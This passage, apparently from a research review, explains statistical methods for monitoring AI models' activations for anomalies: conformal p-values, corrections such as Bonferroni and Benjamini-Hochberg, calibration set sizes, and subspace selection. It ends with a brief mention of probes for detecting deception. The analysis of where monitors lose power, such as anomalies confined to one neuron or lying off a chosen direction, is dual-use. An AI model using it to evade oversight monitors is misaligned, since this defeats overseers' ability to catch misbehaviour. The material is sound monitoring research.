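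The main experiments covered 18 combinations of network, normal dataset and anomalous dataset. At a false positive rate of 5%, MaSF detected 96.4% of anomalous images on average and 83.7% in the worst case. A detector based on Mahalanobis distances averaged 86.1%, with a worst case of 41.9%. The best competitor, which looks for unusual correlations between channels, averaged 94.9%. The best single-layer version of MaSF averaged only 64.7%, so using several layers made a large difference.

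The choice of combining rule had a smaller effect. Simes's formula for both channels and layers averaged 95.3%, as did Fisher's for both, while Fisher's for channels and Simes's for layers averaged 90.1%. Haroush and colleagues suggest that anomalies tend to affect many layers, but that within a layer either only a few channels show the anomaly or the channels are too correlated for Fisher's statistic to be informative. Correlation, or at least evidence spread across many channels, fits better with a further test in which a random 10% of the channels still averaged 95.2%.

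These headline results come from a version of the detector that isn't strictly valid. To match earlier studies, Haroush and colleagues estimated the null distributions from the images used to train the network, then set the 5% threshold on the normal test images. They also tested a version with a proper held-out set on the 12 combinations that had enough images. Its p-values were close to uniform on normal images, as they should be, and it caught an average of 98.1% of anomalies. The original version had the same average on those 12 combinations, so the valid version lost almost no power.

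The anomalies were also easy to detect by the standards of AI monitoring. Most came from a different collection of photographs than the normal images, whereas in the language-model experiments by Johnston and colleagues, normal and anomalous prompts could differ mainly in a name.

### A guarantee for any dependence

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*, kept the individual p-values and used a rule that tolerates any dependence between them. Each p-value is conformal, meaning that it comes from the rank of the new input's score among the scores of a calibration set. (The next section explains the construction.)

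Their rule modifies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which statisticians normally use to control the false discovery rate over many hypotheses. On a normal input every discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of raising an alarm. The unmodified procedure rejects at least one hypothesis exactly when Simes's rule raises an alarm. Magesh and colleagues make it stricter, so that it raises an alarm if, for any i,

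p(i) ≤ iα / [K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)].

The sum in the denominator protects against the worst possible dependence between the p-values. Magesh and colleagues point out that existing results on positive dependence between conformal p-values assume independent test statistics, an assumption that fails when all the scores come from one input. The factor 1 + ε leaves a margin for an unlucky calibration set.

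They prove that if the calibration set is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the detector built on it has a false positive rate of at most α, where δ is a chance of failure that the designer chooses. This is stronger than the usual conformal guarantee, which Haroush and colleagues also rely on. That guarantee limits only the average false positive rate over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so the rate for the one set an operator has may be higher than the limit.

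For 11 scores, a 10% target, ε = 1 and δ = 10%, their condition requires about 10,600 calibration inputs. Their experiments used 5,000, which would satisfy the condition only with a larger ε. They also took the calibration images from the classifiers' training data, so new images could look more unusual than the calibration images, which would invalidate the guarantee. Still, the observed false positive rate stayed below the target in the four settings they checked.

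The detector combined 11 scores for one network and nine for the other. The scores were Mahalanobis distances from several layers, measures of unusual correlation between channels (Gram scores), and an "energy" score from the network's final outputs. The table shows the range of power over four anomalous datasets at a false positive rate of 10%. The normal data was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

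| Method | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, second-to-last layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram scores, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Energy score | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| All scores, alarm if at least half exceed their thresholds | 81.1–91.3% | 81.0–83.8% |
| All scores, Bonferroni | 95.9–97.0% | 91.1–96.5% |
| All scores, modified Benjamini-Hochberg | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

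The combination is more reliable because different scores detect different anomalies. On ResNet-34, the Mahalanobis distances from layers 2, 3 and 5 were useful for three of the datasets but not for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Layer 4 was more useful for SVHN than for the other datasets, so an operator who had to choose one layer in advance could easily have chosen the wrong one.

Most of the benefit came from using all the scores, since Bonferroni's rule was at most 3.4 percentage points behind the modified procedure. The modified procedure can be less sensitive than Bonferroni's rule. With 11 scores, the protective sum is about 3.02, so for the same α and ε the modified procedure has a stricter threshold for each of the three smallest p-values. It raises an alarm that Bonferroni's rule would miss only if at least four p-values are low. The modified procedure therefore suits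 anomalies that affect several scores, as these did, but not those confined to a single score.

The advantage was also less consistent on harder data. An alternative version of the paper, *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), includes results with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, as the normal data. The combination of Mahalanobis and Gram scores caught between 70.8% and 99.9% of anomalies. The lowest rate was on DenseNet with SVHN as the anomalous data, where the Gram score alone caught 77.9%.

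### Corrections on language models

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) applied similar rules to two medical language models, EYE-LLaMA for eye conditions and MentaLLaMA for mental health. Their detector looks for questions outside the model's speciality. In each of three layers, it switches off increasing numbers of the most active neurons until the model's answer changes. A question gets a higher anomaly score for that layer if its answer changes sooner. The detector then converts the three scores into conformal p-values.

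The paper then merges the p-values using one of four rules meant to hold under any dependence: Bonferroni's rule, or a multiple of the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. It multiplies the harmonic mean by ln K. With three layers, that factor is only 1.1, which is too small to prevent some forms of dependence from more than doubling the false positive rate.

On EYE-LLaMA, the observed false positive rate stayed within the target at every threshold tested. On MentaLLaMA, it exceeded some of the higher targets, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the calibration data. If the merging rule is valid, dependence between layers can't have caused the excess, but the rule can't correct p-values that were wrong before the merge.

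*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses the modified Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to combine scores and detect when a language model is likely to give a false answer. The scores are based on output probabilities and on how much repeated answers differ, because outsiders can't access the hidden layers of many models and scoring those layers can take a lot of computation. The experiments therefore support this way of combining scores but don't show how well it works on activations.

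### The resolution problem

All these experiments combined at most a few scores per layer, except for MaSF, which recalibrated the result. Applying Bonferroni's rule directly to individual neurons also requires a lot of calibration data. With 4,096 neurons and a 1% false-alarm target, an alarm requires a neuron with a p-value of at most 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024. But an empirical p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs, so the detector needs about 410,000 of them before it can raise an alarm.

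| Features tested | p-value needed for a 1% target | Minimum calibration inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layer scores | 0.00031 | 3,199 |
| 4,096 neurons in one layer | 0.0000024 | About 410,000 |
| 131,072 neurons in 32 layers | 0.000000076 | About 13 million |
| 4 million SAE latents | 0.0000000025 | About 400 million |

With too few calibration inputs, a detector using the Bonferroni correction never flags anything, so its false positive rate and power are both zero. An activation a thousand times larger than any in the calibration set would get the same p-value as one that was only just the largest. Haroush and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a layer has more channels than there are calibration inputs, so the Bonferroni-corrected p-value is always 1.

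Simes's rule can raise an alarm only for anomalies that affect many neurons. With 10,000 calibration inputs and 4,096 neurons, at least 41 neurons must have more extreme values than they had on any calibration input. The version that allows for any dependence between neurons requires at least 365. Neither version can detect an anomaly in a single neuron, however extreme it is.

Assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution can give smaller p-values. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which locates hardware faults in language models, assumes that a healthy layer's standardised score exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/2). The Bonferroni threshold for L layers is then √(2 ln(L/α)), which at a 1% target is about 4.0 standard deviations for 32 layers and would be 5.1 for 4,096 neurons. In practice, the method uses a threshold of 6 to 8 for models with 20 to 100 layers. Under its own assumption,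 a threshold of 6 would produce fewer than two false alarms per million checks of a 100-layer model, so the extra margin makes most sense if real tails are heavier than assumed. The assumption fails for SAE latents, because a rarely active latent is many standard deviations above its mean every time it fires.

The other way is to calibrate the maximum score on held-out normal inputs, which *ByteMark* suggests when valid p-values are unavailable. A 1% target then requires only 99 calibration inputs, whether there are 32 scores or four million, although a threshold based on so few would be imprecise.

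*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how much the choice of correction can matter. The paper tests whether a language model's activations separate true statements from false ones, and reports the best of 29 layers. To correct for that choice of layer, it randomly swaps the "true" and "false" labels within pairs of statements 200 times and repeats the entire search each time. No shuffled search matched the real result, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. Computing a separate p-value for each layer from the same 200 shuffles and applying Bonferroni's rule would have given a p-value of at least 29/201, or about 0.14.

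Calibrating the maximum doesn't help if the scores themselves are too coarse. Suppose a detector ranks each of 4,096 independent neurons against 1,000 reference inputs and uses the smallest p-value as its score. About 98% of normal inputs will exceed every reference input on at least one neuron and receive the lowest possible p-value, 1/1,001. An anomaly can't score any lower, so no threshold can separate it from those normal inputs. Measuring each neuron in standard deviations avoids these ties, but then the neurons with the heaviest tails dominate the maximum and can hide anomalies in the others.

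## Can calibrating the whole scan on normal inputs replace a correction?

For alarms on single inputs, calibrating the whole scan on normal inputs can replace a correction. A scan may search millions of subspaces, but it returns only the highest score it found for each input. Running the same scan on held-out normal inputs shows how high that maximum usually gets, so the designer doesn't have to count the subspaces or model the correlations between them. Randomisation tests apply the same idea to simulated or shuffled data, while this method uses real activations as the null data.

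### Why the rank is enough

Let s be the scan's score on a new input, and suppose the designer has also run the scan on n calibration inputs. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) studies this p-value in depth, although in its version low scores mark outliers.

To prove that this works, suppose the new input is normal and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that reordering all n + 1 inputs would not change their joint distribution. The scan applies the same function to every input, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to n + 1 (the lowest). The numerator of p is this rank, so p is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1. The probability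 that p ≤ α is therefore ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and this is never more than α. Ties can only increase p, because the count includes calibration scores equal to s.

The number of subspaces appears nowhere in this argument, and neither does the shape of the distribution.

For example, suppose a scan covers all 131,072 neurons in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and reports the largest deviation from the mean. On a new input, the largest deviation is 41 standard deviations. If two of 99 calibration inputs have a neuron at least as extreme, the p-value is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. The monitor raises an alarm if the target false positive rate is 5% but not if it is 1%. At a 1% target, a new input has to score higher than all 99 calibration inputs to raise an alarm, which a normal input does one time in a hundred.

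Calibrating the whole scan on normal inputs is itself a correction, with its size measured from data instead of derived from a formula. As a scan covers more subspaces, normal inputs score higher and the threshold rises with their scores. Anomalies then have to be stronger to trigger an alarm. For independent Gaussian features, the 1% threshold on the largest deviation rises from 4.7 standard deviations with 4,096 features to about 6.0 with four million.

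### Keeping the scan the same for every input

The proof fails if the scan treats the new input differently from the calibration inputs. This happens, for example, when the calibration inputs are also used to estimate means, covariances or an SAE, because they then look more ordinary than new inputs. The calibration inputs must therefore be separate from the data used for fitting, which includes the background set of a subset scan.

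The designer also has to repeat the whole search on each calibration input. In the earlier example, a scan that picked the ten most extreme of 4,096 neurons gave a normal input a distance of about 10.5. If calibration inputs were measured on those same ten neurons, their distances would be only about 3.2, and practically every normal input would get the lowest possible p-value. The scan has to pick each calibration input's own ten most extreme neurons instead. Similarly, a search that uses random restarts must use the same number on calibration inputs as on live ones.

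Retuning the scan after calibration is a subtler mistake. Suppose a designer calibrates a scan of several million SAE latents on 99 inputs, looks at the ten highest-scoring inputs, and removes the latents responsible because they seem noisy. If each high score came from a different latent and those ten inputs otherwise score low, the highest remaining score, which becomes the threshold, is the one that used to be eleventh. A new normal input has its own noisy latents, which are still in the scan, so the false positive rate is about 11% instead of the intended 1%. To avoid this, the designer can use the fitting data to decide which latents to remove, or collect a new calibration set after removing them.

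The last condition, exchangeability, concerns the inputs rather than the scan. It often fails in deployment (a later section explains how), but it doesn't require the inputs to be independent. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one random shift affects every calibration and test input equally. It compares two methods on 1,000 calibration inputs and 100 test inputs, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The first method, which used the exact distribution of a single normal input, went well over the target when the shared shift was large. The second used conformal p-values and met the target for every shift size. It also detected more outliers, because ranking the scores cancels any shift they all share.

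### Choosing a scan and learning from live inputs

Running several scans on a batch of live inputs and keeping the one that finds the most anomalies is another search. Suppose 20 useless scans with unrelated scores each have 999 calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. On a batch of 1,000 normal inputs, each scan raises ten false alarms on average, but the scan that raises the most has about 20. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) warn against this practice in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* and report that it severely inflates false alarms.

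One method offers a valid way to choose between models when some labelled outliers are available, such as known examples of misbehaviour. The simplest version trains one model on normal inputs and another on the outliers, computes a p-value from each, and uses the second p-value to reweight the first. The result is no longer a valid p-value, so the method calibrates it again. An extended version chooses automatically from a collection of models.

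An alternative is to train a classifier to separate normal inputs from known outliers and calibrate its output. This is also valid, but Liang and colleagues found that it sometimes has less power than a model trained on normal data alone, especially when the data have many dimensions and outliers are scarce. In their tests on images, the integrative p-values often had nearly as much power as the best single model chosen with hindsight, and occasionally more. Monitoring activations also involves many dimensions and few known outliers. But labels helped a great deal in the language-model experiments of Chen and colleagues, so the best approach may depend on how closely future misbehaviour resembles the known examples.

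Some detectors, including the best one in the experiments by Johnston and colleagues, also learn from the unlabelled inputs they are testing. Ordinary calibration fails for these detectors. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent neurons with a standard deviation of 1, and a detector looks for the direction in which a batch of 1,000 normal inputs varies most. The batch will have a standard deviation of about 2 in that direction, because the detector chose the direction to fit those inputs. The calibration inputs didn't affect the choice, so their standard deviation is still 1. A threshold that flags 1% of calibration inputs will flag about 20% of the batch.

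Marandon and colleagues solve this by letting the calibration inputs influence the detector in the same way as the test inputs. Their method, AdaDetect, has five steps.

1. Split the trusted inputs into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration inputs with the test batch, without recording which is which.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training part from the mixture.
4. Score each input in the mixture by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belongs there.
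5. Rank each test input's score among the calibration scores to get its p-value.

Anomalies occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them high scores. If the classifier overfits, it will overfit to normal test inputs and calibration inputs alike. The p-values are valid even if the classifier is poor, as long as shuffling the mixture leaves the scoring function unchanged.

If 50 of 1,000 test inputs are anomalous, adding 1,000 calibration inputs cuts the share of anomalies in the mixture from 5% to 2.5%. This wouldn't change how an ideal classifier ranks the inputs, but it gives a real one a weaker signal to learn from. The operator must also wait for a whole batch and retrain the classifier each time, so the method can't stop a harmful output while the model is producing it.

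### How far off one calibration set can be

As the previous section mentioned, the usual conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and an operator has just one. (The guarantee also averages over kinds of normal input, so it allows the pattern that Chen and colleagues found, in which a few clusters of ordinary inputs set off most of the alarms.)

We can calculate how much the true false positive rate varies between calibration sets. For each of the n calibration inputs, let u be the share of all normal inputs that score at least as high. If the calibration inputs are independent and scores are continuous, the values of u are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the ℓ-th highest calibration score, where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. Its true false positive rate is therefore the ℓ-th smallest value of u, which follows a Beta(ℓ,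 n + 1 − ℓ) distribution with mean μ = ℓ/(n + 1) and variance μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2).

With 200 calibration inputs and a 10% target, ℓ is 20 and the distribution is Beta(20, 181). Its mean is 9.95%, and its standard deviation is √(0.0995 × 0.9005/202), or 2.1 percentage points. The true rate will usually be between about 6% and 14%. The table gives results for other sizes.

| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of true rate, 1% target | Chance that true rate exceeds 1.5% | Standard deviation of true rate, 10% target | Chance that true rate exceeds 15% |
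|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.0 points | 22% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 0.3 points | 7% | 0.9 points | Under 0.01% |
| 9,999 | 0.1 points | Under 0.01% | 0.3 points | Under 0.01% |

Low false-alarm targets need more calibration data because the threshold depends on only a few of the scores. With 99 inputs and a 1% target, the threshold depends only on the highest score, and about 14% of calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 2%.

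Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked whether false positive rates follow the Beta distribution, using more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They made 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, set a 10% threshold with each, and measured the false positive rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution. All the images came from one collection, so the check confirms the prediction under favourable conditions but can't show how well it holds on live traffic.

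Bates and colleagues construct p-values with a stronger, calibration-conditional guarantee. For an adjusted p-value p′ and a normal new input, it is

P[P(p′ ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for all t] ≥ 1 − δ.

At least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets give a false positive rate no higher than t, whatever threshold t the operator uses. The designer chooses δ, the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set for which this bound fails.

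A p-value of i/(n + 1) has a true false positive rate equal to the i-th smallest of the n uniform numbers above. To adjust the p-values, the designer finds limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sorted number is below its limit, and then replaces i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. If all the limits hold, no adjusted p-value is smaller than its true false positive rate.

With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, one version of this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The adjustment is proportionally largest for the strongest anomalies, so it matters most when an operator needs very small p-values.

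An operator who needs only one threshold, fixed in advance, can use a smaller safety margin by calculating it directly from the Beta distribution. With 200 calibration inputs and a 10% target, moving the threshold from the 20th-highest calibration score to the 15th-highest gives 90% confidence that the actual false-alarm rate is at most 10%. For a 1% target, the same confidence requires at least 230 calibration inputs instead of 99.

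Published AUROC figures have a similar uncertainty, because researchers estimate the false positive rate from a limited number of normal test inputs. Novello and colleagues recalculated the AUROC of many image detectors using 99% confidence upper bounds on the false positive rate. This typically lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02. For a nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.897 on the harder anomalies. These drops are modest, but they are often larger than the differences between the leading methods.

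### From one input to a batch

Calibrating the scan corrects for the number of subspaces but not the number of inputs. An operator who reviews a day's traffic has one valid p-value per input and has to decide which inputs to flag. These p-values are dependent even if the inputs are not, since they all use the same calibration set. If that set has unusually low scores, every new input's p-value will be too small.

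Bates and colleagues show that when two normal inputs are compared with the same n calibration inputs, the correlation between their p-values is 1/(n + 2), even after applying the same transformation, such as a logarithm, to both. With 999 calibration inputs, the correlation is only about 0.1%, but its effect adds up over a large batch. At a 1% threshold, 1,000 normal inputs produce about ten false alarms, with a standard deviation of 4.4 instead of the 3.1 expected if the p-values were independent.

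Fisher's rule is especially prone to false alarms. Applied across inputs instead of layers, it tests whether a batch contains any anomaly. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test meant to raise false alarms on 5% of normal batches raises them on 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, by contrast, still works. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags those k inputs. With conformal p-values, this is the same as choosing the lowest score threshold at which

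[m/(n + 1)] × (1 + calibration inputs above the threshold) / (test inputs above the threshold)

is at most α. The expression estimates the share of alarms that are false. The calibration inputs show how many normal inputs to expect above the threshold, and the added 1 is a safety margin. Suppose there are 1,000 test inputs and 999 calibration inputs, and the target is 10%. If 60 test inputs and four calibration inputs are above the threshold, the estimate is 5/60, or 8.3%, which is acceptable. If a lower threshold gives 68 and six, the estimate is 7/68, or 10.3%, which is too high.

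Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values are positively dependent. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, like Simes's rule, remains valid under positive dependence, so its false discovery rate is at most α times the proportion of normal inputs in the batch. Marandon and colleagues extend the proof to AdaDetect and show that the rate sometimes equals this limit. With 9,999 calibration inputs, a batch of 950 normal inputs and 50 anomalies, and a 10% target, the false discovery rate is exactly 9.5% if there are no ties. The quality of the scan affects only how many anomalies it finds. The proof doesn't directly apply to the integrative p-values of Liang and colleagues, who use a different procedure to control the false discovery rate.

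This guarantee is less useful when anomalies are rare. If a batch contains no anomalies, every alarm is false, so a 10% false discovery rate allows alarms in up to one such batch in ten. Batches without alarms count as having no false discoveries. An operator who sees mostly normal batches could therefore meet the 10% target even though most alarms over the year are false.

Large batches also bring back the resolution problem. To flag a single anomaly among 1,000 inputs at a 10% target, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.0001, which requires 9,999 calibration inputs. If the batch contains 50 anomalies that all get the lowest possible p-value, 199 calibration inputs are enough. Marandon and colleagues recommend as many calibration inputs as test inputs for general use, but a monitor for one rare event would need many more.

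Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven standard outlier datasets with 6 to 40 features. They split each dataset many times into training, calibration and test sets, with outliers making up 10% of each test set. The detector was an isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest. They set the target false discovery rate at 20% and used Storey's correction, which estimates the proportion of normal inputs and relaxes the threshold accordingly. The table shows the five datasets on which the detector found more than a few outliers.

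| Dataset | Average false discovery rate, ordinary p-values | Rate exceeded by the unluckiest tenth, ordinary p-values | Rate exceeded by the unluckiest tenth, adjusted p-values | Power, ordinary p-values | Power, adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 19.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
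| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

Ordinary conformal p-values kept the average rate close to or below the target, as the theory predicts, but one practitioner in ten would have had a rate of at least 23% to 29%. The adjusted p-values mostly fixed this. They reduced power only slightly where outliers were obvious, but a lot where outliers were hard to detect, including by more than three-quarters on Digits.

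Pooling several inputs can recover some of that power. In a second test, Bates and colleagues used Fisher's rule to combine the p-values of ten inputs at a time and looked for groups that contained outliers. On Digits, at a target false discovery rate of 10%, the power was 96.8% with ordinary p-values and 81.4% with adjusted ones. The design followed a favourable simulation in which half the inputs in each anomalous group were outliers. A monitor could group inputs by user or session, but would gain little if only one input in a session were anomalous.

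### Choosing the threshold after seeing the alarms

A false discovery rate is an average over many batches, and the share of false alarms in any one batch may be much higher. The guarantee also assumes that the operator chose the target rate in advance. An operator who gets too few alarms at 5% may try 10%, and one with time to review only 50 inputs may take the 50 with the lowest p-values.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method gives an upper limit on the actual share of false alarms at every threshold. All the limits hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so the operator can look at the results before picking a threshold.

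Exchangeability determines the joint distribution of the normal inputs' p-values, whatever the scan or the data, so the method can simulate them. It draws n + m random numbers, treats the first n as calibration scores and the rest as test scores, and computes the p-values. After many repetitions, it fits a curve G(t) such that, in 90% of simulations, the share of p-values at or below t is at most G(t) for every t. At most mG(t) normal inputs in the real batch should then have p-values that low. Dividing mG(t) by the number of inputs flagged at t gives the limit on the share of false alarms.

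Suppose the curve allows for up to 22 normal inputs with p-values of 0.01 or less in a batch of 1,000. If the scan flags 60 inputs at that threshold, at most 22 of the alarms (37%) are false, so at least 38 are real outliers.

Two refinements make the limits tighter. The first uses a good limit at a strict threshold to improve the limits at looser ones, since relaxing the threshold enough to add five alarms can add at most five false alarms. The second replaces m with an estimated upper limit on the number of normal inputs in the batch, which helps most when outliers are common.

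Song and colleagues tested the method on simulated 50-dimensional data with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, of which 10% were outliers. The limits held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90%. They held in 92 of 100 runs on a related task, choosing promising drugs from a dataset of about 30,000 drug–target pairs.

Song and colleagues also used the drug data to imitate an analyst who works without such limits. The analyst starts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 5% target and raises it in steps of five percentage points until it selects at least 5% of the candidates. The final target understated the actual share of false discoveries, while the new limits stayed above it. The limits can be much higher than the true share at a single threshold, because they have to hold at every other threshold too. In a batch with few or no anomalies, the limit will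 often be 100%, so it can't rule out that every alarm is false.

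## Does fixing the subspaces in advance keep alarm rates valid?

Fixing the subspaces in advance keeps the alarm rate valid, provided the tested input doesn't influence the choice. Calibrating a whole scan also gives a valid rate, but a wide scan needs a high threshold, which misses weak anomalies. Zimek and colleagues recommend searching less, by choosing a few subspaces without knowing the object being tested. This can make a monitor much more sensitive, but only to anomalies that appear in the chosen subspaces.

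### What an advance choice secures

Choosing only a few subspaces reduces the number of tests. Twenty subspaces still need a correction for multiple testing, but it is much smaller than the correction for 4,096.

Choosing the subspaces without seeing the input prevents data-snooping bias. A designer uses other data to pick a subspace S and has a valid test for every subspace that might be picked. The input is independent of the choice, so for each possible S, a normal input fails the test with probability at most α. The average over the possible choices of S, which is the overall false alarm probability, is therefore also at most α.

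The argument holds no matter how many subspaces the designer compared beforehand. The designer can compare a million subspaces on old data and keep one, and the detector then runs only one test on each new input. As with any fitted detector, though, the designer has to set the threshold on normal inputs that weren't used in the comparison.

The alarm rate can also be valid when the subspace is poorly chosen. A direction drawn at random and then fixed has a false positive rate of exactly 1% if the threshold is set correctly, although it will detect almost nothing.

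### Picking a subspace for each input

Some methods choose a different subspace for every input. *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2009) introduced one such method, the subspace outlier degree.

1. For an input x, it finds a reference set of similar data points, namely those that share the most nearest neighbours with x.
2. It selects the attributes in which the reference set varies little, meaning that the variance is below 0.8 times the average over all attributes.
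3. It measures how far x lies from the reference set's mean in those attributes alone, and divides the distance by the number of attributes selected.

The subspace depends on x only through its neighbours. The method doesn't look for the attributes in which x itself is extreme, so it avoids the worst of the bias. Zimek and two colleagues, who all co-wrote the 2009 paper, criticise a different method, HOS-Miner, for data snooping. HOS-Miner systematically searches for the subspace in which a given point has the highest score.

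Still, x determines its own neighbours, so the proof above doesn't apply, and a p-value that treats the selected subspace as fixed isn't guaranteed to be valid. Calibration can guarantee validity if the monitor repeats all three steps on each calibration input and always draws the neighbours from the fitting data.

Zimek and colleagues criticise the last step as too simple. An input one unit from the mean on each of 4 selected attributes scores 0.5, while an input one unit from the mean on each of 100 scores only 0.1, so the score tends to be higher in small subspaces. The second step is also affected by chance. With 50 reference points and 4,096 independent neurons of equal true variance, about 650 neurons would still fall below the cut-off.

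The published tests were easier than that. Kriegel and colleagues hid 20 outliers among 430 ordinary points that formed a cluster in three attributes, then added up to 97 irrelevant attributes. With 100 attributes, the method still ranked 17 outliers ahead of the first ordinary point, while two detectors that used every attribute had become much less accurate. However, the irrelevant attributes had about 13 times the variance of the relevant ones, which made them easy to exclude.

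### Ranking subspaces before scoring anything

*HiCS* (Keller, Müller and Böhm, 2012) separates the search for subspaces from the scoring of anomalies. It ranks subspaces by "contrast", which measures how strongly their attributes depend on each other. To estimate contrast, it repeatedly picks one attribute at random, keeps only the data points whose other attributes fall within randomly placed ranges, and tests whether the chosen attribute is distributed differently among those points than in the full data. If the attributes are independent, restricting some of them shouldn't change the distribution of the others.

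Dependence matters because Keller and colleagues want to find what they call non-trivial outliers, points whose combination of values is much rarer than the individual values would suggest. In the earlier example of two neurons that normally rise together, the input with +2 on one and −2 on the other is such a point. If the attributes of a subspace are independent, the probability density of any combination is the product of the individual densities, so the subspace can't contain a non-trivial outlier and there is no need to search it.

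The method starts with pairs of attributes and builds larger groups from the pairs with the highest contrast. In their experiments, Keller and colleagues kept the 100 best subspaces and scored each data point by averaging its local outlier factors across them. They advise against using the maximum because it is very sensitive to fluctuations, especially with many subspaces. So reporting the most alarming of 100 subspaces still requires a correction, even if the subspaces were fixed in advance.

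Applying this to a language model would take some changes. Keller and colleagues measured contrast on the same data they then ranked, including the outliers, but a monitor should measure it only on trusted inputs. Their synthetic tests used up to 100 attributes, which form 4,950 pairs, while a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs.

Bacher, Ben-Gal and Shmueli (2021), in *A Non-Parametric Subspace Analysis Approach with Application to Anomaly Detection Ensembles*, also group related attributes, but they learn the groups from normal data alone and keep every attribute. They argue that a designer who has seen only normal data can't tell which attributes a future anomaly will affect, and so might discard the only ones it affects.

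### How much power an advance choice buys

The benefit of knowing where to look is easiest to calculate for an idealised layer of 4,096 independent Gaussian neurons with known means and variances. The anomaly shifts the input by δ standard deviations along one direction, and the monitor has a false positive rate of 1%. The question is how large δ must be for a 90% chance of an alarm. (The figures of 2.6, 4.7 and 14.6 in an earlier section were for a 50% chance.)

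If the designer chose the direction in advance and knows which way the anomaly will shift activations along it, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations. Shifted inputs have a mean of δ and a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, so they exceed the threshold 90% of the time if δ is 2.33 + 1.28 = 3.61.

If the anomaly lies on one unknown neuron and the monitor scans every neuron, the Bonferroni threshold is 4.71, and δ must be 4.71 + 1.28 = 5.99.

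The squared Mahalanobis distance of the shifted input has mean 4,096 + δ² and variance 2(4,096 + 2δ²), and the threshold is about 4,309. With δ² = 339, the mean is 4,435 and the standard deviation is 98, so the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The required shift is therefore √339, or 18.4.

The table adds some cases in between. Its fixed subspaces contain the anomaly's direction, and the monitor measures Mahalanobis distance within them.

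| What the monitor checks | Shift needed for 90% power, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One direction fixed in advance, sign known | 3.6 |
| One direction fixed in advance, either sign | 3.9 |
| A fixed subspace of 10 dimensions | 5.2 |
| Each of 4,096 neurons, anomaly on one of them | 6.0 |
| A fixed subspace of 100 dimensions | 7.9 |
| Every direction in the layer | 18.4 |

Scanning neurons can detect a relatively small shift here only because the anomaly sits on a single neuron. If the anomaly is spread evenly over 100 neurons, the scan needs a total shift of about 27 to detect it, which is more than the full Mahalanobis distance needs.

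The named direction doesn't have to be exactly right. If it makes an angle θ with the anomaly, the shift along it is δ cos θ. A direction fixed in advance therefore outperforms the full Mahalanobis distance whenever cos θ is above 0.2, which allows an error of up to 79°. But almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. For a random direction, cos θ is typically about 1/64, so the anomaly would have to shift the input by about 230 standard deviations to be detected, and if the direction is exactly perpendicular, the monitor can't detect the anomaly however large the shift is.

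### When the chosen direction is the wrong one

Probes show how well researchers can specify a direction in practice. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations, and a linear probe scores each input along one direction. Much of the recent work is on deception, and it compares how well probes detect the kind of deception they were trained on with how well they detect other kinds.

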